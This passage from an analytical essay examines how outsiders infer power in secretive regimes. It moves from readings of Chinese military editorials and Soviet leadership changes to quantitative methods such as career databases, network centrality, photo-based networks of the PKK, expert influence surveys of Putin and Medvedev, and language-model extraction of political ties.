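Tang concluded that the two generals had probably resisted Xi's demand that the army be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, based partly on what Zhang himself had said. In a November 2025 article, Zhang listed a major improvement in joint operations, in which the services fight together, as a goal for 2035, not 2027. In speeches that March, neither he nor Liu mentioned the chairman responsibility system, though both had in earlier years. Zhang's own words from before his fall are better evidence of a disagreement than the editorial, which gives only his accusers' version.

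Most of the seven differences have more ordinary explanations. Of the nine men the October editorial concerned, only He Weidong and Miao Hua, the head of political work, sat on the commission until their fall, so "senior cadres" was a natural description of the group. Zhang and Liu both belonged to the commission, so an editor would more naturally write about damage to its leadership. They were also its top operational commanders, which makes a charge about combat capability less surprising. Official texts already linked corruption to readiness for war by then. Wuthnow (2026), in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, cites a circular that told military inspectors to focus their anti-corruption work in 2025 on combat readiness.

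The seven differences also aren't seven independent signs. The same few people presumably drafted each editorial, and one instruction to be harsher about disobedience could have produced several of the changes. An analyst would need many more than two editorials to see how much such texts normally vary, and programs can now compare texts in bulk.

The inference about private gain was the weakest. In January, PLA Daily (2026) had accused Zhang and Liu of fostering "political and corruption problems", a phrase missing from Tang's table. Jiang (2026), in *'Zero tolerance' in anti-graft war*, a report for the state-owned *China Daily*, presented the editorial as a statement against corruption. In early February, PLA Daily called both men corrupt in the headline of another commentary, *Advancing with a Strong Sense of Mission and Responsibility* (2026). Igarashi (2026), of the Japanese defence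 ministry's research institute, thought in *中国軍最高幹部粛正と統制の行方* that bribery could not be ruled out, since Zhang had once run equipment procurement.

The two editorials also appeared at different stages of the cases they covered. According to Xinhua's *China expels 9 senior officials, former officials from CPC, military* (2025), investigators had already reported their findings on He Weidong and the others, and the party had expelled them. In January 2026 the investigation of Zhang and Liu was only beginning. If the party simply reserves the missing phrases for expulsions, they should have appeared when it expelled Zhang.

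Two of the four did. On 21 September 2026 the Politburo approved the expulsion of both generals. Xinhua's notice, *张又侠、刘振立严重违纪违法被开除党籍军籍* (2026), said that they had abandoned their original mission and lost party principles. PLA Daily's follow-up editorial, *坚定不移全面从严治党、全面从严治军* (2026), repeated both phrases. The absence that Tang had found meaningful in January was at least partly due to timing.

The September editorial kept three of the charges Tang had singled out: damage to the political building of the army, to combat capability and to the state. It dropped the charges that Zhang and Liu had trampled on the chairman responsibility system, harmed the authority of the commission's leadership and betrayed a heavy responsibility. By the logic of the original comparison, dropping "trampled" should make open defiance of Xi look less likely. If a defender of the theory replies that the leadership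 had decided to stop publicizing the defiance, both the presence and the absence of the word count as support, so the word is not evidence for the theory.

The party's findings included large bribes in return for promotions, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). This does not refute Tang's broader account, because Tang had written that almost all senior Chinese officials have some exposure to corruption and that what matters is whether Xi chooses to act on it. Wuthnow, who attributes most of the recent military purges to a drive for readiness, also warned in February that the regime may manufacture such statements to justify removing officers for political reasons. A dispute over Taiwan could have led Xi to act on bribes he had tolerated for years, and the official notice would probably have read much the same.

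## Reading appointments, dismissals and policy reversals

Analysts who distrusted official wording could study careers instead. Soviet newspapers announced most senior appointments, and anyone with a card index could look up where a man had worked before. From such records analysts infer a patron-client network, meaning the ties between a senior politician and the people whose careers that politician has advanced. They usually go about it like this:

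1. List each official's posts, with dates and superiors.
2. Find pairs who worked in the same place at the same time, one under the other.
3. See whether the junior's promotions followed the senior's.
4. See whether the junior lost ground when the senior did.

A typical entry in *The Balance of Power*, a CIA study of 1948 to 1950, records that Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of state planning, disappeared in March 1949 and that "a reported Malenkov adherent" named Maksim Saburov took his job. A reader would naturally count that as a gain for Malenkov.

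Inferring loyalty from a shared posting is the weak step. Suppose that 80% of a leader's clients once served with him in a certain province, but so did 20% of other officials. The likelihood ratio is 4. If one official in ten is a client, finding the shared posting raises the probability only to 4/13, or about 31%. In *For an Eclectic Sovietology*, written for American intelligence officers in the 1960s, Shryock made fun of colleagues who ignored this problem. They would connect two men who had served in Leningrad a decade apart, and treat any such link as a permanent alliance.

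Dismissals can also be routine. *Turnover and Family Circles in Soviet Administration* describes David Cattell's research on local government in Leningrad. Cattell thought Moscow deliberately rotated officials to stop them from forming local cliques. If he was right, a provincial secretary might lose his post because he was due to be rotated, regardless of who his patron was.

### The circular flow of power

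Appointments seemed especially important in the Soviet party because a general secretary who filled enough provincial posts was choosing the people who would elect him. The historian Robert Daniels called this the "circular flow of power". The general secretary's staff chose the party secretaries who ran the provinces. Those secretaries controlled the selection of delegates to the party congress, and many of them sat on the Central Committee, which elected the general secretary.

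This was the usual explanation of how Stalin had beaten better-known rivals in the 1920s, although *The Bolshevik Party Transformed* (Harris, 2017) argues that historians still misunderstand Stalin's rise because they tend to treat it as planned. This explanation also gave analysts a reason to watch Khrushchev, who became the senior man in the Secretariat when Malenkov left it in March 1953. Bulganin replaced Malenkov as prime minister in February 1955, but the Harvard specialists quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Experts Warns of Alarm Party* all correctly stressed Khrushchev's strength, because he controlled the party apparatus.

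The theory worked best in June 1957, when most of the Presidium wanted to remove Khrushchev and the Central Committee, which included many people he had promoted, overruled them. But in October 1964 a Central Committee with even more of his appointees accepted his removal, and his successor was Brezhnev, whose career he had advanced for years. Officials appointed by a leader also want to keep their jobs, and Khrushchev's constant reorganisations had put those jobs at risk. Counting a leader's appointees is a reasonable way to estimate how many people have had reason to be grateful to him, but a less reliable way to predict how many will vote for him.

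### Malenkov's resignation

Analysts also read policy changes as evidence about power. If a leader is publicly identified with a policy and the regime drops it, they infer that he has lost. This inference holds only if the policy was really his, the regime really dropped it, and it did so against his wishes. Malenkov's case shows how hard it is to establish any of these.

In August 1953 Malenkov promised the Supreme Soviet that food and consumer goods would be plentiful within two or three years. This "New Course" meant faster growth for light industry (such as cloth and shoes), while Soviet doctrine gave priority to heavy industry (steel, machines and weapons). On 8 February 1955 an official read Malenkov's resignation to the Supreme Soviet. In *Statement to the Supreme Soviet* (Malenkov, 1955), he pleaded inexperience, accepted guilt for the state of agriculture, and called heavy industry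 "the only correct foundation" for the party's farm programme.

There had been plenty of signs beforehand, most of which the CIA's *Resignation of Malenkov* (1955) collected that September:

- In November 1953 Khrushchev attended the meeting in Leningrad that removed its party chief, Vasily Andrianov, long considered a Malenkov protégé.
- In December 1954 the government announced the execution of a former police chief, Viktor Abakumov, for faking the "Leningrad case", a purge widely attributed to Malenkov.
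- On 24 January 1955 *Pravda* attacked economists who wanted light industry to grow as fast as heavy industry. The article, Shepilov (1955), in *The Party General Line and Vulgarizers of Marxism*, likened their views to those of Bukharin, whom Stalin had shot.
- The Supreme Soviet met a month earlier than usual. By 6 February more than half its speakers had mentioned Khrushchev and none had mentioned Malenkov.
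- A visiting party of American journalists asked repeatedly to interview Malenkov. Officials ignored this and offered them Bulganin.

Even so, *The End of a Thaw* (Stuart, 1955) reports that Western diplomats "gasped with astonishment" at the announcement, while the Soviet audience seemed to take it as old news. Many of them already knew, because Khrushchev had told the party members among the deputies in a closed meeting that morning (Wilson Center, *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group*, 1955).

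Three explanations competed at the time: Malenkov had lost a power struggle, he had lost an argument over policy, or the leadership needed someone to blame for bad harvests. Some of the CIA's analysts doubted that the consumer programme was even his, since every leader had endorsed it when the occasion required, "including Khrushchev himself", as Time's *The Voice of Inexperience* put it. The best evidence that it was his was subtle. In October 1953 two ministers, Anastas Mikoyan and Alexei Kosygin, praised Malenkov alone when discussing consumer goods and Khrushchev alone when discussing farming, although they could easily have credited "the Party and Government". The agency concluded that Malenkov was probably the programme's main author, but that he could not have pushed it through without a majority of the Presidium.

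The closed meeting bears this out to some extent. Khrushchev read out a Central Committee decree of 31 January that charged Malenkov with setting light industry against heavy industry, and with much that his public letter had omitted. It said he had been under Beria's influence, had backed Beria's proposal to give up socialism in East Germany, and had tried to lead the party Presidium as well as the government. It also said that his warning that a world war could mean the end of civilisation might discourage people from resisting imperialism. Malenkov accepted all this and told the meeting that his public statement "does not completely exhaust all the reasons". Analysts who saw a policy dispute and those who saw a struggle for power could therefore both find support in the decree, although Malenkov's opponents had written it and had good reason to make the list long.

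Khrushchev also told the deputies that he could not say Malenkov was against heavy industry, and promised that the removal did not mean "goodbye boots and other goods". This fits the economic figures better than the denunciations in *Pravda* do. The 1955 budget cut the allocation for light industry by 16% and raised that for heavy industry by 27%, though part of the increase was a change in accounting. But the CIA pointed out that the original plan had called for investment in light industry to jump by 90% in 1954 and then grow only a little. Investment actually grew by about 50%, and farm output by 3%, so there weren't enough raw materials to justify catching up. Malenkov's own allies might have had to cut the light industry budget too. The agency judged that the leadership had adjusted the New Course and not abandoned it.

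### What the winner did next

Many observers assumed that Khrushchev would carry out the policies he had invoked to attack Malenkov. On 10 February the CIA reported that most government spokesmen in Western Europe expected Moscow's propaganda, at least, to become more belligerent. The British Foreign Office thought that a regime under Khrushchev would be less intelligent, more emotional and tougher.

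Within six months the Soviet Union had signed a treaty withdrawing its troops from a neutral Austria, reconciled with Yugoslavia, offered new disarmament proposals and attended a summit with the Western powers. The CIA's *From the January Plenum to the July Plenum (1955)* (1958) called Malenkov's own efforts at conciliation "cautious and tentative" by comparison. Khrushchev later adopted other positions he had attacked. In 1956 he declared that war with the capitalist countries was no longer inevitable. By 1963 his party was lecturing the Chinese that an atomic bomb does not distinguish between classes, which is close to what Malenkov had said about civilisation. In May 1961 he told visitors to a British trade fair in Moscow that light and heavy industry would now grow at the same pace.

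Stalin had done something similar in the 1920s, when he defeated the party's left wing with Bukharin's help and then adopted much of its programme of rapid industrialisation. Khrushchev, though, may simply have changed his mind, as the Soviet economy grew a great deal in the six years between Malenkov's fall and the trade fair. These reversals therefore don't prove that leaders used policies only to attack their rivals. It is safer to treat an attack on a policy as decent evidence of who opposes whom, without relying on it to predict what the attacker will do in office.

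Alliances shifted as well as policies. *Differences in Temperament Among Soviet Leaders*, a CIA paper, records that Dmitri Shepilov, who wrote the *Pravda* article against the consumer goods line, fell alongside Malenkov in the summer of 1957. The appointments of 1955 also did not fit neatly with a factional explanation. Khrushchev's grip tightened when Nikolai Shatalin, who had handled party appointments and was thought close to Malenkov, left the Secretariat for a post in the Far East. But the minister of culture, who also had apparent links to Malenkov, was replaced by someone analysts had once commonly called a Malenkov protégé. The CIA warned that many of the changes probably reflected a search for competent managers.

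### Constant struggle or a dominant leader

In the 1960s several writers used episodes like Malenkov's fall to develop a general account of Soviet politics, known as the conflict model. Its best-known proponents were the British historian Robert Conquest, the American political scientist Carl Linden, and Michel Tatu, who had reported from Moscow for *Le Monde*. They argued that because a Soviet leader had no fixed term or fixed powers, he had to keep winning support, and any failure gave his rivals an opening. In their view, rivals limited Khrushchev's power even after his victory in 1957, when he looked supreme.

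Defence policy was a typical case. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would cut the armed forces by 1.2 million men. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which embarrassed Khrushchev because he had staked a lot on better relations with Washington. In July 1961 he suspended the cuts and raised military spending. Linden and Tatu thought his colleagues had forced him to retreat. Critics such as T. H. Rigby, an Australian specialist on the Soviet party, thought that Khrushchev dominated his colleagues and made his own policy changes. Berlin was in crisis that summer and President Kennedy was increasing the American defence budget, so even a leader with no rivals might have done the same.

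Both accounts predict the retreat, so the retreat hardly helps in choosing between them. More useful evidence would be whether someone else had argued for the new policy before the leader adopted it, whether the leader's clients lost posts at about the same time, and whether he returned to the old policy once outside conditions allowed. Aleksei Kirichenko, a client of Khrushchev's from Ukraine, lost his seat in the Presidium in May 1960, which the conflict school could cite. But he had already lost his post in the Secretariat in January, well before the Soviets shot down the U-2.

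Khrushchev's removal in 1964 proved that his colleagues could get rid of him, but it supported the conflict model less than it seemed to. *Pravda* then complained of "hare-brained scheming" and hasty decisions, the complaints one would expect about a leader whom nobody had managed to restrain. Records available since 1991 generally show him dominating his colleagues in these years. The conflict model also shares the weakness Dahl found in theories of hidden elites, because it can attribute a leader's successes to his coalition and his failures to his opponents.

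The two sides may have been describing different periods. *The USSR Oligarchy or Dictatorship* notes that collective rule lasted five to seven years after Lenin, Stalin and Khrushchev each left power, and that a dictator needs many years to accumulate power. The CIA's *From the July Plenum (1955) to the 20th Party Congress* describes Khrushchev in 1955–56 as "unquestionably 'number one'" but without the full support of the Presidium. An analyst who applied either model to all of Khrushchev's rule would have been wrong for part of it.

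In *Ten Theories in Search of Reality* (1958), the sociologist Daniel Bell listed Kremlinology as one of ten approaches to Soviet politics. Others started from psychoanalysis, Marxism, or Russia's geography or national character. Shryock discussed Bell's survey and complained that the rival schools in Washington despised each other and that their analysis suffered. In 1955, analysts who read *Pravda* might have noticed that Khrushchev was fighting Molotov, but they did not ask what the fight was about. The political scientists followed the negotiations over Austria but were sure that Moscow would never give ground anywhere, so the Austrian treaty surprised almost everyone.

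Shryock wanted working groups and a journal in which the schools would have to read one another's work. He may have been too optimistic about Austria, because it is easy to see in hindsight which two facts belonged together. His proposal is still sound, because a budget, a career and an editorial are closer to independent evidence than three editorials are.

### What a purge can mean

A leader who dismisses powerful people must have some power. Beyond that, a purge is ambiguous, because a strong leader can purge his rivals, a frightened one can purge people who might become rivals, and one who chose badly can purge his own mistakes. Some further evidence is more likely under one explanation than under the others:

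| Explanation | Who falls | What tends to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Rivals and their clients | The leader's own people fill the posts, and policy moves his way |
| Fear | Anyone with troops, police or a large following, including the leader's appointees | New guards and garrison commanders; powerful posts split up or left empty |
| Failed earlier choices | The leader's appointees in offices that performed badly | Inspections, and successors with different skills or backgrounds |

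Other people may instead have forced the purge on the leader. In that case, we would expect his clients to lose their posts to his rivals' clients, and his favourite policies to suffer.

A leader's travel is an unreliable sign of his power, because it shows how safe he feels and he may be mistaken. In 1955 the CIA reasoned that Khrushchev could not be facing sharp opposition, because he kept leaving Moscow for days at a time. In 1964 he was on holiday at the Black Sea when his colleagues organised his removal.

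Guoguang Wu, a Stanford political scientist and former speechwriter for the Chinese leadership, tallies recent purges in *Changes of Factional Dynamics under Xi Jinping* (*China Leadership Monitor*, 2026). By April 2026, he reports, the Chinese Communist Party had punished or placed under investigation 47 members and alternates of the current Central Committee, or 12.5%. At the same stage, the share was 5.3% for the committee elected in 2012 and 0.8% for the one elected in 2017. Five of the seven members of the Central Military Commission had also fallen. Many of the purged officials had risen under Xi, which has led some observers to ask whether he is losing control.

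Wu thinks not, based on leaders' careers. He defines a faction as a network around a powerful leader whose members' careers have overlapped. In the Politburo of 2012 he finds nine people with ties to Hu Jintao or the Communist Youth League, eight with ties to Jiang Zemin, and nobody who was clearly Xi's protégé. By 2017 at least twelve were Xi's men, and in 2022 leaders with networks independent of him virtually disappeared. The remaining leaders then formed their own factions under him. For example, Premier Li Qiang had worked for Xi in Zhejiang province, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had known him in Fujian.

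These smaller factions compete by collecting evidence of corruption, which is easy to find, and taking it to Xi. While Xi still had rivals, he had good reason to protect an accused follower, because losing one would have helped them. Now that he has none, he can let the follower fall, provided that he controls the heads of the smaller factions. On this account, more purges of Xi's own people are compatible with his dominance. Wu suggests that rivalry with Zhang Youxia brought down He Weidong and Miao Hua, and that Zhang then became dangerous because no other general could balance him. If so, Xi purged Zhang out of fear. Tang had attributed Zhang's fall to a dispute over preparations for war with Taiwan.

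The account is plausible, but the careers support it less than they seem to. They can show that Li Qiang and He Lifeng met Xi in different provinces, but not that the two men lead rival groups or that anyone brought Xi a file on an enemy. Wu concedes that individual affiliations are open to question and calls informal politics among the darkest parts of a "black box". The theory may also fit any purge, because the fall of a rival's client and the fall of Xi's own client are both consistent with it. It would be hard to defend if Li Qiang or another head of a smaller faction fell and people with no connection to Xi took over the vacant posts, especially if his policies changed at the same time. Statistical studies of promotion can at least test whether shared postings with a leader predict advancement better than chance.

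## Measuring power with text and network data

To test whether shared postings predict advancement, researchers need data on many careers and some measure of success. For *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) built a biographical database of China's Central Committee and looked for what raised an official's rank at the party congresses held since the economic reforms began. Education, the revenue a province collected and ties to top leaders all made a substantial difference. The study found no evidence at any of the congresses for the popular theory that the party promotes provincial leaders whose economies grow fast.

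Ranking several hundred officials is difficult because the party reveals only part of the order. It lists full members of the Central Committee by the number of brush strokes in their surnames, but lists alternates by the votes they received. Outsiders therefore know the exact order of the alternates, and that every full member ranks above them, but not how most full members rank among themselves. Researchers can simplify the analysis by dropping everyone whose exact rank is unknown, or by treating each rank as a separate observation. *Small Sample Properties of Partially-Observed Rank Data Estimators* (Adolph 2011) tested such shortcuts on simulated data, where the right answer was known, and found that their estimates were sometimes biased and their margins of error very inaccurate. Ranks depend on one another, since nobody can move up a list without pushing someone else down, and the method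 in the 2012 study accounts for this.

The finding supports the Kremlinologists' habit of tracing careers, but it doesn't show favoritism, because a leader may simply know which former colleagues are competent. A shared background also doesn't always help. Economists who compared candidates from the same cities and colleges have since found that sharing a city or college with a sitting Politburo member was associated with a lower chance of joining the Politburo, perhaps because people with the same patron compete for the same seat.

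Analysts can also use ranked lists to measure, more crudely, how much a leadership has changed. The simplest method counts the pairs of people whose order flipped from one list to the next. If A, B, C, D becomes A, C, B, D, one of the six pairs has flipped. *Circulation of the Elite in the Chinese Communist Party* uses more elaborate measures of the distance between lists, which also account for how important each change was. These measures distinguish the irregular upheavals of the party's early years from the more orderly successions later. An analyst can infer from a large distance that something happened at the top, but not who was responsible for it.

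### What counts as a tie

Most network studies use the same method. Researchers turn sources such as official biographies, news articles or photographs into records of who was where with whom. They then decide which of these records count as a tie, a choice that matters more than the mathematics that follows. Finally, they compute a score for each person's position in the network and compare the scores with something they know from another source.

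In *Uncovering Political Promotion in China*, Z. Wu (2019) built three networks from the biographies of 4,057 Chinese officials. The first linked people from the same city and had 59,306 ties. The second linked people whose work or schooling had overlapped in the same municipality for at least six months, and had 655,769. The third linked officials to whoever had promoted them at one important step in their careers, and had only 3,905.

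Under the overlap definition, the average official has ties to about 320 others. Even if every promoter had worked alongside the person promoted, fewer than 1% of these ties would connect an official to a promoter. A computer that treats every overlap as an alliance can now repeat 650,000 times the mistake that Shryock's colleagues made by hand when they saw an alliance wherever two men had served in Leningrad.

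Wu then predicted the rank each official finally reached, and was right 72% of the time, including for officials left out of the fitting. But the model also used each official's year of birth, year of joining the party and year of an earlier promotion, which should predict a good deal by themselves. High rank can also produce a good network position as easily as the reverse, because high officials have had more years to form ties and more chances to promote people.

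### Three measures of centrality

Centrality measures how well connected a person is within a network, and there are several ways to calculate it. Let a_ij be 1 if persons i and j have a tie and 0 if they don't.

- Degree centrality is the number of ties a person has: k_i = Σ_j a_ij.
- Betweenness centrality measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others: b_i = Σ σ_st(i) / σ_st. The sum runs over every pair s and t of other people, σ_st is the number of shortest paths between them, and σ_st(i) is the number of those paths that pass through i.
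- Eigenvector centrality gives more credit for ties to people who are themselves well connected: x_i = (1/λ) Σ_j a_ij x_j. Each score depends on the neighbours' scores, so a computer has to solve for all of them at once. In a connected network, λ is the one value that allows every score to be positive.

In a simple example, a private secretary carries papers between four officials, A, B, C and D, who have no other contact. The secretary has a degree of 4 and each official has a degree of 1. The officials form six pairs (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD), and the only path between each pair runs through the secretary. The secretary's betweenness is therefore 6, the maximum, and each official's is 0. For eigenvector centrality, λ is 2, the secretary scores 1 and each official scores 0.5.

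The secretary ranks first on all three measures but decides nothing. Even if A rules the country, A gets the same scores as B, C and D.

The secretary might be powerful. A secretary who holds back awkward reports controls what the ruler knows, and a ruler can become a figurehead this way. But the diagram and the numbers would be the same if the secretary passed everything on honestly. To tell the difference, an analyst would have to know what was in the papers, or see whether decisions changed when a new secretary took over.

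Betweenness is also very sensitive to missing ties, which is a serious problem in a secretive regime. If A and B share a dacha, the secretary's score drops from 6 to 5. If all four officials play cards together every Sunday, it drops to 0. An outsider who knows only about the folders would calculate 6 in both cases.

### Photographs of the PKK

Ballinger (2022), in *Insurgency as Complex Network*, was able to compare centrality with an outside estimate of rank. The PKK, a Kurdish militant group that fought the Turkish state for decades, published online obituaries of its dead, often with group photographs. Ballinger downloaded 19,115 of these images and automated what Kremlinologists had done by eye with pictures of the Soviet leadership.

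A neural network turned each face into a list of 128 numbers, chosen so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. A second program grouped similar faces, and each group became one person in the network. Two people had a tie if they appeared in the same photograph, and the tie was stronger the more photographs they shared. The resulting network contained 2,999 people, most with no ties, and had a connected core of 491.

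Ballinger measured rank using the Turkish government's wanted lists, which offer rewards of between 500,000 and 10 million lira, depending largely on the person's place in the hierarchy. He matched 126 people on the lists to faces in the network. He divided the three centrality scores by the number of photographs a person appeared in, so that people would not score higher just for being photographed often. The table gives the share of the variation in rewards that each measure explains.

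| Measure | All matched people | Without the most-wanted list |
|---|---|---|
| Number of photographs | 9% | 7% |
| Degree | 54% | 11% |
| Betweenness | 39% | 19% |
| Eigenvector | 17% | 8% |

Degree, the number of different people someone posed with, was the best sign of rank, and much better than a plain count of photographs. But the figure of 54% depends heavily on the 28 people with the highest reward, and it falls to 11% without them. Some fall was inevitable, because removing the top category leaves less variation to explain. Still, the method is clearly best at separating famous commanders from everyone else, and the Turkish government already knew who those commanders were. Turkish officials may also have set some rewards after looking at the same kind of photographs, in which case the two rankings are not fully independent.

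Cemil Bayik, a founder of the PKK and one of three members of its Executive Committee, never appears with another top leader in nearly 20,000 photographs. Ballinger attributes this to a leadership struggle that Bayik lost after the PKK's military defeat in 1999, and argues that the network shows his marginalisation even though he kept a high title. If so, the network reveals the kind of gap between formal and real authority that Kremlinologists most want to find.

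A more mundane explanation is that Bayik moved to diplomatic work and spent much of his time in Iran, so he had few chances to pose with fighters, however much influence he had. Lasting marginalisation is also hard to reconcile with his appointment in 2013 as co-chair of the PKK's umbrella organisation, where he replaced Murat Karayilan, one of the most central people in the photographs.

Abdullah Öcalan, the PKK's founder, is an even harder case. The program repeatedly detected his face on flags, paintings and lapel pins, and Ballinger reasonably discarded these images because they did not show him meeting anyone. Turkey has held Öcalan in prison since 1999, so he could not pose with new recruits. Yet in 2025 he called on the PKK to dissolve, and within three months it announced that it would. Counting the people photographed with him could not have measured this authority.

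### Counting praise and coverage

Text offers far more data than photographs, and most of it concerns leaders whom officials have reasons to praise. In a 2008 paper, Victor Shih, the promotion study's first author, used provincial newspapers to find out who praised Jiang Zemin, China's leader until 2002. Jiang had promoted the "Three Represents", a slogan about whose interests the party stood for. Shih measured how eagerly newspapers in 22 provinces repeated it between 2000 and 2004, and found more enthusiasm in provinces that Jiang's protégés governed.

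He argued that flattery is informative because it harms the flatterer. Colleagues despise a bootlicker, and an official who has grovelled to one leader in public will struggle to join a rival's faction if that leader falls. An official who flatters the leader anyway is probably loyal, so a leader can use the campaign to check on his followers.

Zeng's *Changing Manners of Displaying Loyalties through Ideological Campaigns in post-Deng China* repeated the exercise for 2005 to 2012, when Hu Jintao led the party, using newspapers from every provincial unit except Shandong. The pattern had reversed, with Hu's protégés less likely than other officials to echo his main slogan, the "Scientific Outlook of Development". Jiang's old followers were less likely to echo either man's slogans. Zeng suggests that known protégés had other ways to show loyalty, such as voting with their patron in the Central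 Committee or protecting his family's businesses, while officials without connections had little to offer but praise, and that campaigns had become a way to recruit followers.

This is plausible, though the opposite finding would also have been easy to explain. The reversal is a problem for anyone who uses praise as a sign of ties to the leader. Heavy use of the leader's slogan in a provincial newspaper made it more likely under Jiang that a protégé ran the province, but less likely under Hu. The likelihood ratio went from above 1 to below 1 within a few years, so an analyst relying on a careful estimate from 2004 would have drawn the wrong conclusion in 2008. As Zeng acknowledges, the comparison between the leaders is imperfect because Jiang had already retired by the time of the later data.

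Kyle Jaros and Jennifer Pan used software to count mentions of people and organisations in nearly two million provincial newspaper articles from 2011 to 2014, the years around Xi Jinping's rise. The coverage showed power becoming more personal and more centralised, as most observers believed. But party organisations received less coverage, which did not fit the common view that the party was tightening its control, and the trends varied widely between provinces.

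Propaganda officials decide how prominently a Chinese newspaper covers the top leader, so a count of his name largely measures their instructions. The count is still some evidence of power, because somebody has to be able to give those instructions. But a group that ruled through a figurehead would also have good reason to put him on the front page, so heavy coverage barely helps to distinguish a ruler from a figurehead. Variation among provincial newspapers may be more useful, since it suggests that local editors or their bosses had some choice.

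*Do Winners Spread More Words?* finds that competition between factions shapes how local Chinese media report corruption investigations, so a run of bad news about one faction may indicate who controls the newspaper as much as who is in trouble. In Russia, *Personalization and Elite Rhetoric* (Baturo and Khokhlov, 2025) treats repression and the leader's popularity as influences on how officials talk about policy. An increase in praise for the leader could therefore come from fear, officials' wish to associate themselves with a popular leader, or a real change in who makes decisions.

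### Separating the office from the person

Vladimir Putin's four years as prime minister gave researchers an unusually good chance to measure the gap between title and influence. The constitution barred him from a third consecutive term as president, so in 2008 he handed the presidency to Dmitry Medvedev, a long-standing associate, and became Medvedev's prime minister. This made Medvedev formally the more powerful of the two.

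Baturo and Elkink's *Office or Officeholder?* used a monthly survey that a Russian polling company and the newspaper *Nezavisimaya Gazeta* had run since the 1990s. About 50 experts scored leading politicians' influence from 1 to 10, and the published results listed the top hundred. The data covered 484 people over 197 months, from November 1994 to March 2011. The survey essentially used Floyd Hunter's method of asking well-placed people who has influence.

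The researchers split each score into two parts:

influence score = β₁ × office + β₂ × person + general trend + error

One way to measure power is adapted from educational testing. An examiner can separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question if many students answer the same questions. Here, politicians take the place of students, and offices take the place of questions. The method works because politicians move from one office to another and others replace them.

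In an invented example, a president with a score of 9 becomes prime minister and scores 8, so the presidency is worth one point more than the premiership. The previous prime minister scored 5, so the new one is personally worth three points more. The new president scores 7, two points less than his predecessor, who still outscores him as prime minister.

The experts rated the premiership as steadily less influential during Putin's presidency, and considered Mikhail Fradkov, who held it until 2007, an unimportant bureaucrat. When Putin took the job in 2008, its rating jumped. Baturo and Elkink conclude that he clearly surpassed Medvedev in overall influence, although Medvedev held the most powerful office.

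For the hundred leading politicians, however, the office mattered about twice as much as the person (β₁/β₂ = 1.99). The ratio fell from 2.04 in the years up to 2003 to 1.49 afterwards, as Putin's associates took over. These figures depend on assuming that neither a person's own influence nor an office's powers change over time. When Baturo and Elkink allowed both to rise or fall steadily, the ratio dropped to 1.18, though they caution that this figure is harder to interpret. Either average can mislead someone looking for a figurehead, because the top post can be an exception in a country run mostly through official posts.

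The scores measure reputation, and the 50 experts' ratings are not independent because the experts follow the same news. The researchers checked whether the experts were merely reacting to appointments and found that they also responded to approval ratings, media coverage and, for officials responsible for energy, the oil price. A politician could therefore have raised his score by appearing on television more often.

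Later events supported the experts. In September 2011, six months after the data end, Medvedev proposed that Putin return to the presidency, and Putin did so in 2012. But Medvedev was not a complete figurehead. In March 2011 Russia abstained on the United Nations resolution that authorised air strikes in Libya, letting it pass. Putin compared the resolution to a medieval call for a crusade, and Medvedev publicly called such language unacceptable. The dispute was a rare case that met Dahl's conditions, with the two men openly wanting different things, and Medvedev's policy stood. He seems to have had real authority over at least some foreign policy, but not over who would be the next president.

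Such arrangements are fairly common. According to Baturo and Elkink, 117 effective rulers between 1946 and 2008 were not the nominal head of government, and they account for 9% of the years in the data. Of these rulers, 57 were general secretaries of ruling parties, whose power was openly known. The other 60 held neither the top national post nor the top party post. Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic, for instance, installed four different presidents, one of them his brother. These figures give an analyst a rough prior estimate of how likely such an arrangement is, although they include only the hidden rulers whom somebody noticed.

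Baturo and Elkink (2016), in *Dynamics of regime personalisation and patron-client networks in Russia, 1999–2014*, used the expert surveys to date the growth of Putin's personal rule. They reasoned that patrons become more powerful as they gain clients or as their clients gain influence, and compared Putin's clients with those of other patrons. By this measure, Russia was a personalist regime as early as 2004 and strongly so from 2006. Both dates precede the 2008 job swap, which may help explain why Putin could risk it.

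The best-known measure for comparing countries comes from the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz. For each dictatorship in each year, they answered eight questions about the leader, such as whether he personally controls the security services, whether he controls appointments to the ruling party's executive committee, and whether that committee is a rubber stamp. A statistical model similar to the one for Russia combines the answers into a single index. Researchers can use the index to compare different leaders, or the same leader in different years, on a consistent scale. The data start in 1946, so they cover Stalin's last years but not his rise to power.

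The index is useful for studying hundreds of regimes at once, but it can't settle a dispute about one of them. One of its questions is whether the leader controls the security services, which is what analysts disagree about when a leader may be a figurehead. The people who code the answer use the same histories and news reports as everyone else, so the score is based on their judgment of the disputed question.

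### Language models and the missing answer key

Collecting ties by hand is slow, and language models can now do much of it. *Mapping Political-Elite Networks in Europe with a Multilingual Joint Entity-Relation Extraction Pipeline* (Solovev and Lasser, 2026) describes a system that processed samples of 300,000 Austrian and 500,000 Polish news articles. The system finds the people and organisations in an article, matches them to entries in a public database so that "Tusk" and "Donald Tusk" are treated as the same person, and extracts relations of 102 types, such as "employer", "criticizes" and "investigated by". It also labels each relation as cooperation or conflict.

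They validated it at two levels. At the level of single articles, they used 100 Polish texts in which trained annotators had marked the relations. The articles supported 57% of the relations the system extracted (its precision), and the system found 49% of those the annotators had marked (its recall). The annotators had missed about a quarter of the correct relations that the system found. Language models also helped judge which answers were correct, so the test was not purely a comparison with human readers.

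The second check compared the finished networks with recorded history. The Austrian network showed the rise and collapse of the BZÖ, a party that the populist Jörg Haider founded in 2005, and the movement of its politicians to successor parties at roughly the right times. Individual errors evidently did not hide the overall pattern. But the researchers had first merged duplicate names by hand and corrected mistaken identities and relations against the source articles, which is much easier when accurate accounts have already been published.

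Several of the remaining errors would be serious for a Kremlinologist. Only 18.5% of the pairs of politician and office that the system recorded matched the database, partly because the system recorded candidates for a post as holding it. Haider was the most central person around the BZÖ on all three measures the researchers used, although he died in 2008 and the articles run to 2017. Newspapers keep writing about people who no longer make decisions, and the share of Haider's mentions that also involved a failed bank peaked in 2014, six years after his death.

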